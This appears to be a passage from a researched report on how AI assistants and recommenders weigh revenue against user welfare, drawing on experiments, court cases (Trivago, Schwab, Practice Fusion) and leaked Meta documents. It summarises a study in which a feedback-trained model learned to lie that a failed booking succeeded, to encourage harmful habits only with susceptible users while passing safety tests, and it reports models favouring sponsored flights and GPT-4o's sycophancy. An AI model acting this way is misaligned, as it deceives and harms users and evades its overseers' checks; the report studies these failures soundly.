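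### Harm that drives nobody away

In the calculation, the only protection for travellers is that more of them leave after C than after A. If 2% left after either hotel, C would earn eight times as much as A at any discount factor and over any horizon. People leave only if they notice the harm and have somewhere better to go.

Someone who clicks on a poor search advertisement can see at once that the page is useless, but a traveller who sees only C may enjoy the stay and never learn that A was better. A field experiment can't detect this kind of harm, because nobody changes their behaviour. Asking people what a service is worth to them, as in the Facebook study, doesn't reveal it either, because they can't account for a loss they don't know about.

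An experiment at one company also leaves the rest of the market unchanged. Pandora listeners who heard too many advertisements could switch to another service. If every service had increased its advertising too, fewer listeners would have had a reason to leave, and Pandora's losses would have been smaller even though listeners were worse off. Users may be even less likely to leave an assistant that has learned their preferences over months of conversation, since a rival would have to start again.

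These experiments involved feeds, radio, shops and search pages, not assistants. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) includes a study in which 208 British participants imagined that ChatGPT had introduced a version with ads. Such a survey can record first impressions, but Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully.

Companies can also predict which users will leave and treat them better than the rest. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), Snap withholds particular kinds of advertisement from random groups of users and uses the results to estimate how much seeing those advertisements reduces each person's activity. It runs 18 models that make these estimates for hundreds of millions of users every week, and it can use the scores to adjust the value it places on showing an advertisement to a given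 person. Snap's stated aim is a better experience and more revenue in the long term. But the scores measure lost activity, so a user who dislikes advertisements but remains just as active gets less protection than one who dislikes them equally and would cut back.

A second Pandora experiment suggests how this can harm users. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a test that varied the number of advertisements for more than seven million people over 18 months. The researchers used the results to design a policy that gives different listeners different amounts of advertising. They estimate that it would raise profits from subscriptions by 7% without reducing profits from advertising. To get as many subscribers with the same policy for everyone, Pandora would have had to increase advertising by more than 22%. Although the personalised policy accounts for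 how people respond over the 18 months, including whether they start paying for a subscription, it would still reduce listeners' welfare by an average of 2%.

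## Can harm to users be measured well enough?

The deployer can't detect every harm from lost customers, so it needs to estimate user value. Any weight or minimum it sets then applies to that estimate. The hotel example has mostly assumed that the deployer knows the exact values. Suppose instead that it estimates them from reviews and gets C's value wrong.

| Offer | True user value | Estimated user value | Commission |
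|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |

All three offers now meet a minimum of 7. C pays the most, so an assistant that maximises revenue within the limit recommends C, and the traveller gets 4. A weighted sum fails too, because at λ = 0.5 C scores 11.5 and A scores 10.5.

The same error would not harm the traveller if the hotel paid a low commission. If C's commission were 2, the assistant with the minimum would still recommend B, because B pays more. The traveller loses only when the deployer overestimates an offer that also pays well.

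### Why optimisation finds the errors

Estimates that are right on average don't solve the problem. Suppose a city has 100 hotels like C, each worth 4 and paying 8, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. About seven of them will have an estimate of 7 or more. All seven pay more than B, so the assistant picks one of them, and nearly every traveller gets a hotel worth 4.

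The deployer could leave a margin for error by raising the minimum to 10. The chance that at least one of the 100 hotels meets it would fall to about 13%. But if the estimates for A and B were equally noisy, the new minimum would exclude A half the time and B more than 90% of the time.

Errors in estimating what is good for users can also rise with revenue. A hotel that pays a high commission to win bookings may also pay for flattering photographs or give a free drink to guests who leave a review. Both can raise the estimated quality of a stay without improving it. Training has a similar effect on an assistant's prose, because it reinforces a high-scoring answer whether the answer helped the user or the reward model scored it too high.

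### What happens to the things an objective omits

An estimate of harm can also leave out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, a system whose objective has such an omission eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount.

In their model, the world has L attributes, such as a hotel's price, its quietness and the honesty of its description. People's utility rises with each attribute (a lower price counts as a higher value). Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising. The system's objective depends on only J of them, where J is less than L.

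The proof first shows that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, lowering it a little would free resources that the system could use to raise an attribute in its objective. This would increase its score, so the state couldn't have been final.

People might still be better off overall if the measured attributes had improved enough. The second step rules this out. For any level of utility, however low, one of the possible states that provide at least that much has the highest score on the objective. From that state, the system can make the same exchange again and score higher. The new state must provide less utility than the chosen level, because it scores higher than every state that provides at least that much. A system that keeps maximising its objective must therefore end up below that level.

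The argument relies on these assumptions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the set of possible states that provide at least a given utility is compact, which ensures that one of them has the highest score.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The objective never changes, and the system maximises it as far as resources allow.

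Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content recommender. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only the first two. With illustrative starting values, the result looks like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
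|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, so a designer who checked only partway through would conclude that the objective worked. It then falls below its starting level while the objective keeps improving.

The same argument applies to a minimum on user value that covers only measured attributes. The system can raise revenue by lowering an unmeasured attribute while the measured ones stay the same, so it still meets the minimum.

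How much a real deployer should worry depends largely on how far the omitted attributes can fall. An assistant that chooses among three vetted hotels can't leave the traveller with less than 4. An assistant that writes free text can do worse, for example by misleading the traveller about what a room is like. The easiest assumption to doubt is that all attributes compete for the same resources. If quiet hotels also get better reviews, an assistant trained on reviews will favour quiet hotels even if nobody measures noise.

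Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to keep updating the objective to cover what people currently care about most, relative to the resources each attribute uses. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If it might waste resources, the only safe instruction is to switch off at once. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their paper among works that discuss a third approach, limiting how strongly a system optimises.

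### What Twitter's engagement ranking missed

The theorem doesn't show how far common proxies are from user value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured that gap for Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering.

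In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They left out advertisements. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

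The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the political tweets the algorithm selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets.

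Across all tweets, however, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. Engagement was therefore a weak predictor of what people said they wanted overall, and for political tweets it predicted the opposite of what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers about what they wanted to see. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. So even a measure that matches what people say they want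 can leave out something that matters, such as how they come to see their opponents.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study compared the lists at only one point in time. The engagement algorithm had supplied about half the tweets available for re-ranking, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

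### Training on a thumbs-up

Unlike a ranking algorithm, which can only choose among existing posts, a language model can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage those habits.

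Only some people would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with fewer susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A measure of harm averaged over all users would hardly have changed. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) showed no difference from the original model.

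Attempts to fix the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about its success, but it learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

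No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected harmful answers to earn good ratings. The experiments therefore show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often that happens in commercial assistants.

Later evidence from real conversations supports part of the concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common risk was false beliefs, and it was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

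Ratings fell only when users noticed the harm. Conversations got fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when people sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it, but more than average when people appeared to adopt false beliefs. Ratings can therefore reveal that a hotel room disappointed a traveller, but not that the traveller still holds a false belief.

A reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did somewhat better than raw ratings, but not well enough to serve as a safeguard. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful dependence, and used the reward model to choose the best. The share of chosen answers that were harmful didn't change much when the reward model had more answers to choose from.

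User feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Models trained only to predict text and imitate example answers already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

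Deleting a feedback reward therefore won't necessarily produce a candid assistant, because developers' choices of example answers matter too. But the preference training in these models used fixed sets of compared answers, while Williams and colleagues studied repeated training on reactions to the model's own latest answers, which gives a model many more chances to learn what pleases people. Fixed sets may still carry some of the same bias toward pleasing people. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, and that preference data rewarded this.

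### Asking people what they value

A company can ask users what they value instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta showed random users short surveys between videos, with the question "How well does this video match your interests?" Meta found that its earlier rules for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong. Social Media Today reports that the figure rose to more than 70% after Meta built the answers into its recommendations.

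Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for this difference, and trains a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. The predictions reintroduce error, since the ranking system favours videos whose value the model overestimates. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms, likewise identified the quantity and quality of data as barriers to using such signals.

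A survey also measures only what its questions cover. Someone trying to stop gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) therefore defines its goal as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the settings users choose as the most reliable evidence, although only a fraction of users change them. Where neither settings nor surveys are available, it treats the accounts people follow as a possible indicator, and predictions based on other users' explicit answers as a reasonable substitute.

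The institute also recommends that outsiders survey people about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it. Such surveys can show that a design is failing many of its users, but they can't be used to score an individual video or hotel.

### Waiting before asking

A traveller knows more about a hotel after the stay than when booking, so later feedback can reveal harm that immediate feedback misses. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its April 2025 account of the flattering GPT-4o update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

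Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Training could reward clearer thinking, less regret and progress towards goals, measured days or weeks after a conversation. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The choice is meant to prevent paternalism, because an assistant trained for someone's long-term good might otherwise override what they want.

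Delayed outcomes are expensive to collect and hard to trace to a single answer. Suppose travellers rate their holidays out of 10, the ratings have a standard deviation of 2 because of weather, illness and company, and a worse hotel lowers the average by 0.2. The deployer would need about 1,600 travellers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could learn almost nothing about one recommendation from one traveller's rating. Anderson and colleagues warn that training then tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

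Simulation can shorten the wait. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators see a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they judge it. For the hotel assistant, they would read about a noisy night at C before rating the recommendation. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this training produced more useful advice than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture complicated long-term effects. The delayed judgement will also miss the loss if the simulated traveller never finds out about A.

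### Penalising changes in what people want

None of these measures can be trusted if the system also changes the preferences people use to judge it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose scoring each recommendation by three sets of preferences: those the user has now, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations. The last set is a proxy for how people's tastes would change without a recommender.

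In the earlier example, months of steering raised the traveller's valuation of C from 4 to 10. Suppose it would have stayed at 4 without the steering. With equal weights, C scores 10 + 4 + 4, or 18. A traveller who has not been steered values A at 10 by all three standards, so A scores 30. The steering still raises C's score, but not enough to beat A.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. The recommenders used reinforcement learning to look ahead over a series of choices.

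| Engagement value, judged by | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Without it, the recommender changed users' preferences so much that its choices had negative value when judged by their original preferences.

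A real deployer would have to estimate all these preferences from past choices. When the researchers did so, their estimated total for the manipulative recommender, the one without the penalty, was 8.91, well above the true 6.33. Their estimate for the recommender with the penalty was slightly too low. The estimates still ranked the two correctly, so a deployer could use them to choose between systems that differ this much. But because they overrated the manipulative recommender, a deployer should be wary of using them to certify that a system is harmless.

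The method also penalises good changes, such as learning to enjoy a new kind of music, and it requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers set up their simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real people may be more complicated.

Ignoring changes in preferences can even make a harm penalty useless. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, consider a platform that never recommends harmful content. Users can still find it elsewhere when they reject the platform's recommendations. The platform maximises

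click probability − λ × probability of harm

where λ is the weight on harm. Suppose one in ten of the items people find for themselves is harmful. If preferences never change, the probability of harm is 0.1 × (1 − click probability). More clicks then always mean less harm, so the best policy is to maximise clicks whatever the value of λ. A platform could announce an enormous weight on harm without changing a single recommendation.

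What people watch can change what they look for next, and can lead them to seek harmful content elsewhere. Chee and colleagues developed a training method that accounts for this. In simulations based on film ratings, it did up to 77% better than simpler methods at combining clicks with harm reduction. But the method requires the platform to know how recommendations change people's tastes, and in the simulations the researchers supplied that knowledge.

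### When a rough measure is good enough

A deployer can use a rough measure to guarantee against gross harm, even when the measure is too rough to guarantee against small losses. If its estimates are never more than 2 too high, requiring an estimate of at least 7 guarantees the traveller at least 5, which excludes C. If they can be 3.5 too high, the same requirement guarantees only 3.5, which no longer excludes C but still excludes a fraudulent listing worth 0. To guarantee 7 with such poor estimates, the deployer would have to require at least 10.5, which none of the three hotels could meet.

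OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. Its standard tests and A/B tests had looked good, and the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. In response, the company has committed to blocking launches on the basis of imperfect measures or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that this approach is weakest when harm is subtle. Their filter recognised open encouragement of drug use and false claims about bookings, but it often missed subtle discouragement. A limit on a measure's error is useful only if it holds for the answers the system learns to give, and training against a measure tends to produce answers that it misjudges. A deployer can reduce this problem by keeping one measure, such as an independent survey of regret, out of training and using it only to decide whether to release a model. If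 the deployer tests enough candidate models, one may still pass by luck.

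## Do deployers keep the limits they set?

A deployer that can measure harm well still has to decide how much to allow, and it usually earns more by allowing more. In the hotel example, the deployer earns 4 per booking with a user-value minimum of 7. If it lowers the minimum to 4, the assistant can recommend C, which doubles the deployer's income. The deployer can make this change at any time, and travellers see only the recommendation.

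Court judgments and leaked documents show how several companies handled the same choice. The most complete record is on Trivago, a hotel price comparison website. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Trivago in 2018, and two expert witnesses examined its algorithm.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago collects hotel room prices from booking sites. Its main income is the fee a site pays each time a traveller clicks on one of the site's offers, whether or not the traveller books. Each site bids how much it will pay per click. In television advertisements, Trivago told Australians that it made it easy to find the "ideal hotel for the best price".

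The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes how, for each hotel, Trivago displayed one booking site's offer in large green type, three more beside it in smaller type, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button. The case concerned the choice of the green offer, not the order of the hotels. Because the competing offers were for rooms at the same hotel, the difference in price is a reasonable measure of what a traveller lost, and few records of deployed systems come this close to measuring user value.

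The algorithm gave each offer a score and put the highest-scoring one on top. Its main inputs were the room's price, the payment per click and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the payment. It also used a quantity called gain, an estimate of what Trivago would earn by showing the offer:

gain = predicted click-through rate × payment per click × priority modifier

Trivago was therefore weighing revenue against user value in one score, with low price as a proxy for user value. It also hid any offer that fell below a minimum payment per click, however cheap the room was, but set no minimum for user value.

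### Price or payment?

The ACCC's expert, Bajanov, and Trivago's expert, Parkes, studied data from four cities on three dates. They disagreed widely about how much the payments mattered.

| Expert | Question | Importance of price | Importance of payment per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajanov | Which differences between offers explain the actual winners? | 0.7% to 1.0% | 52.9% to 59.2% |
| Parkes | How would the winners change if prices or payments changed? | 45.5% to 60.0% | 33.8% to 44.8% |

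The experts agreed that each method was valid for its own question. Parkes explained the gap by comparing it to a neighbourhood where all the flats rent for about the same amount. A study of which flats people choose there might find that natural light matters and rent doesn't, but only because nobody can let an overpriced flat.

Suppose each booking site's score is 5 × payment − price, and the highest score wins. Three sites offer a room at 200, 202 and 204, and pay 1, 2 and 3 per click. Their scores are −195, −192 and −189, so the most expensive of the three wins. A fourth site that charges 260 and pays 3 scores −245, so its high price rules it out. The first three are close enough in price that payment determines the winner.

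A deployer could therefore truthfully say that price has the largest weight in its score, even though payments usually decide which offer people see. The weight alone doesn't show how often revenue changes the result.

The experts did agree on the results. In 66.8% of listings, the top offer was dearer than the cheapest one Trivago had received, including offers it didn't display. Their figures break down like this:

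| Top offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% dearer | 9.4% |
| 10% to 20% dearer | 8.6% |
| More than 20% dearer | 2.7% |

Most of the price gaps between the top offer and the cheapest were small, but a promise to keep the gap within 5% would have been broken in about one listing in five. When the top offer was more expensive, Trivago earned more per click from it than from the cheapest offer in 95.9% of cases. Parkes called the payments a tie-breaker, but the judge doubted that the term fit when the price gap was large.

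### Trivago's two defences

Trivago argued that a high payment was a sign of a good offer. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its visitors book, and people are more likely to book a better deal. Parkes looked at 85 top offers from 2019 that cost more than the cheapest offer displayed for the same hotel, and compared the two. Where extras such as free breakfast and free cancellation differed by a statistically significant amount, the top offers were better.

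This theory is reasonable, but the judge didn't accept that the evidence supported it. Neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid, and a site might also bid more because it keeps a larger share of each booking. Parkes hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, and his comparison left out cheaper offers that Trivago had hidden. The algorithm used no information about a room except its price. Trivago said the priority modifier reflected quality, but at best it measured the quality of the booking site's web page.

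The other defence was disclosure. From August 2017, travellers who moved the mouse over an information button could read that the ranking took account of the "compensation" booking sites provided. In April 2019 Trivago added a visible line of text, "How payments to us affect ranking". Travellers could also see other prices by clicking the "More Deals" button, which from December 2017 displayed the lowest of them.

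Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, when three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) that the explanations were "opaque and insufficient". Many travellers would never find the hidden text, and those who did would not learn how much the payments mattered. The judges found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Trivago had chosen unclear language on purpose. Even the lowest price behind "More Deals" might not be the lowest available, because the minimum payment had already removed some cheaper offers. In just over a year, travellers clicked on a top offer in 20 million sessions but saw the extra deals in fewer than 5 million.

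### What travellers lost and Trivago gained

The Federal Court of Australia decided the penalty in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Between December 2016 and September 2019, travellers clicked about 57 million times on top offers that weren't the cheapest. About 3% of clicks led to a booking. From the available data, Trivago and the ACCC estimated that travellers who booked through these offers paid A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after cancellations. If the 3% rate applied to these clicks, the A$37 million comes to a little over A$20 per booking.

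Trivago earned an extra A$53 million to A$58 million from the same clicks, so it gained more than travellers lost, as the deployer does with hotel C. A rule that maximised the combined total for Trivago and its users would have allowed the arrangement, although the extra income came from the booking sites.

The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, and Trivago proposed no more than A$15 million. The judge set it at A$44.7 million after taking off 10% for Trivago's help in preparing the agreed figures.

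Whether the fine would deter another company depends on how you measure the gain. A fine deters if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the company gains. Trivago said it made only about A$1.7 million in profit from the extra income. If that was the gain, the fine deters as long as the chance of being caught is above about 4%. The judge thought most of the extra income was a benefit too, because Trivago spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising that brought in more travellers. If the gain was A$53 million, the fine is too small even if the regulator always catches the company.

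Trivago's thin profits also help explain why it would have found a limit hard to keep. Its Australian business made about A$6.7 million in net income from 2017 to 2019. It would have made a heavy loss if its costs had stayed the same and it had not had the extra click income.

Trivago apologised and said it had put new compliance policies in place. There was no evidence it had compensated anyone. The judge also barred Trivago for five years from presenting its top offers as the cheapest or otherwise the best when they weren't. But the order doesn't forbid Trivago from including payments in the score or limit their weight, so Trivago could comply by describing its top offers more honestly while choosing them the same way.

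### Meta's limit on the cost of enforcement

Meta's rules prohibit scam advertisements, which gives Facebook and Instagram users a kind of minimum protection. But scammers pay for their advertisements, so Meta loses income when it enforces the rule. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents about how Meta handled this conflict. Its stories appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

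According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could take no action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. For the first half of that year, this limit was about $135 million out of $90 billion. It also covered revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate advertisements by mistake. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. Removing about 4% of these would have reached the limit if no other advertisements replaced them.

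Under Meta's allowance, the team must protect users as well as it can while keeping revenue above a fixed level, which is the reverse of a user-value minimum. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Fortune (2025) adds that when staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams wouldn't object "given the revenue impact".

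Meta also banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. If banning were the only tool, that threshold would be right for a company that considered wrongly banning one honest advertiser as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in place. Meta was sometimes even more lenient with large customers, some of whom had more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

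Besides banning advertisers, Meta began in 2024 to charge suspected scammers more in its auctions so that they would win less often. These "penalty bids" resemble the penalty that a Lagrange multiplier puts on breaking a limit during training, except that Meta collects the money, so it earns more from each scam advertisement that still gets through. Stone said that in tests after the change, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly.

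Meta's advertising business with China provides better evidence of what can happen to a limit that works. Chinese companies bought more than $18 billion of advertising from Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta then asked the team to pause its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

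Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure, but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Meta had estimated internally that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue came from scams and other banned advertisements, a figure Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". According to the documents, Meta planned to cut that share to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

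Meta also compared its income with the fines it expected, which were up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion it earned every six months almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Its leaders had decided, according to the same document, to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy. Reuters later reported, in a story published by Interaksyon as *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), that Meta had resisted verifying the identity of all advertisers, partly because it would lose revenue.

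### Amazon's advertisements in search results

The evidence against Amazon is weaker, because no court has yet ruled on it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and 17 states sued the company in September 2023. The FTC (2023) alleges in its complaint that Amazon's store once gave priority to relevant, unpaid search results and is now cluttered with paid ones. The fees for these placements are the revenue term, and the harm to shoppers is that they have to search through worse results.

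Amazon's safeguard was its own standard for which advertisements were relevant enough to show, and it counted those that fell short as "defects". Fortune (2023) reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives to accept more defects. The FTC says that advertising brought in more money than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. If that is right, a company with excellent data worked out the long-run cost of treating its customers badly and decided that the advertising revenue outweighed it.

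An Amazon spokesman told Retail Dive that the claim about defects was "grossly misleading and taken out of context", and cited research in which most consumers found its advertisements relevant and useful. A judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. That date may change, as Amazon and the FTC have disagreed over whether to keep it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. The trial may not settle the dispute over advertisements, because much of the case concerns Amazon's rules about sellers' prices.

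In August 2026 the FTC brought another case, this time over Amazon's advertising auctions. It alleges that Amazon secretly raised prices for over a million brands and sellers for more than seven years, and that these businesses passed most of the cost on to shoppers. Amazon replies that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid and that it puts relevance ahead of the highest bid. If the FTC is right, businesses with their own money at stake failed for years to notice that Amazon had changed how its auctions set prices. Shoppers have much less information, so they would be even less likely to notice a change in the weight on revenue.

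### Revenue in the rules around the software

In two older cases, people wrote the revenue interest into the software's rules. The SEC announced in June 2022 that three companies in the Schwab group, a large American broker, would pay $187 million to settle charges about an automated investment adviser. The adviser charged no advisory fee, but it kept part of every portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own bank earned money by lending out.

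Schwab assured clients that a disciplined investment method determined how much cash they held, and that assurance was their safeguard. According to the SEC, Schwab based the amount on how much it wanted to earn, and its own analyses showed that the cash would leave clients with less money under most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. It said it was proud of a product that let people avoid an advisory fee by holding some cash, and that it didn't hide that it made money.

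Software can choose every other investment in the client's interest and still produce this result. The SEC proposed its rule on conflicts of interest in such software a year after the settlement. Suppose the hotel deployer trains its assistant on user value alone, but requires it to send at least three in ten travellers to C. Average user value still falls from 10 to 8.2, so a promise about the objective is incomplete unless it also covers the constraints.

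Practice Fusion supplied American doctors with medical records software that displayed prompts about treatment while they worked. An opioid manufacturer paid the company nearly $1 million for a prompt about pain that was meant to increase prescriptions of the manufacturer's drugs. In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken kickbacks from the manufacturer and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations.

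The revenue term was the sponsor's fee, and the people at risk were patients, who never saw the prompt. The US Department of Justice found that Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the medical guidelines behind such prompts and decide when the prompts appeared. Doctors would have expected those guidelines to be the safeguard, but a system that followed them perfectly would still have served the sponsor.

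### Limits that held

These five companies aren't a fair sample, because regulators sue and employees leak documents when something has gone wrong, and a limit that works rarely leads to a lawsuit or a news story. From outside, five failures among ten companies would look much the same as five among ten thousand. The cases are therefore much better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they fail.

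Published research on ranking systems has the opposite bias, because company staff write much of it and tend to describe successes. For example, Taobao's revenue rose while its system kept to the overall limit on advertisements, so the company had no reason to abandon the limit.

It is harder to find a company that kept a limit at a financial loss. Google's engineers say its cut in mobile search advertisements was good for business, so that case doesn't qualify. OpenAI probably gave up some usage when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, but it did so after the release and amid public criticism, so keeping the model would have hurt the company too. Meta's penalty bids may be the closest example, since Meta says they reduced both scams and revenue. The loss was slight, though, and Meta has not published the amount.

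Facebook and the Android app store give up some advertising income by showing few or no ads to long-running comparison groups. But they do this to measure the effects of advertising, and the results help them decide how many ads to show everyone else.

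## Do assistants put users first when a sponsor pays?

A ranking formula applies whatever weight its owner sets, but a language model might recommend A even when its system prompt asks it to favour C, because developers train assistants to be helpful. That would protect travellers from a deployer that abandons its limits. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether models behave this way, mostly by adding a commercial instruction to the prompt and counting how often the model put the sponsor first.

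### Seven conflicts of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe seven situations in which an assistant can serve either the user or the company. They based these situations on US advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful and relevant. They tested 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

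In the first five situations, the model is an assistant on a flight-booking site that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt suggests favouring those airlines but doesn't require it. In the last two, the model helps with a maths problem or advises someone who is short of money.

| Situation | What favours the company | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, one sponsored and dearer | Recommending the dearer one | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
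| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored flight anyway | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
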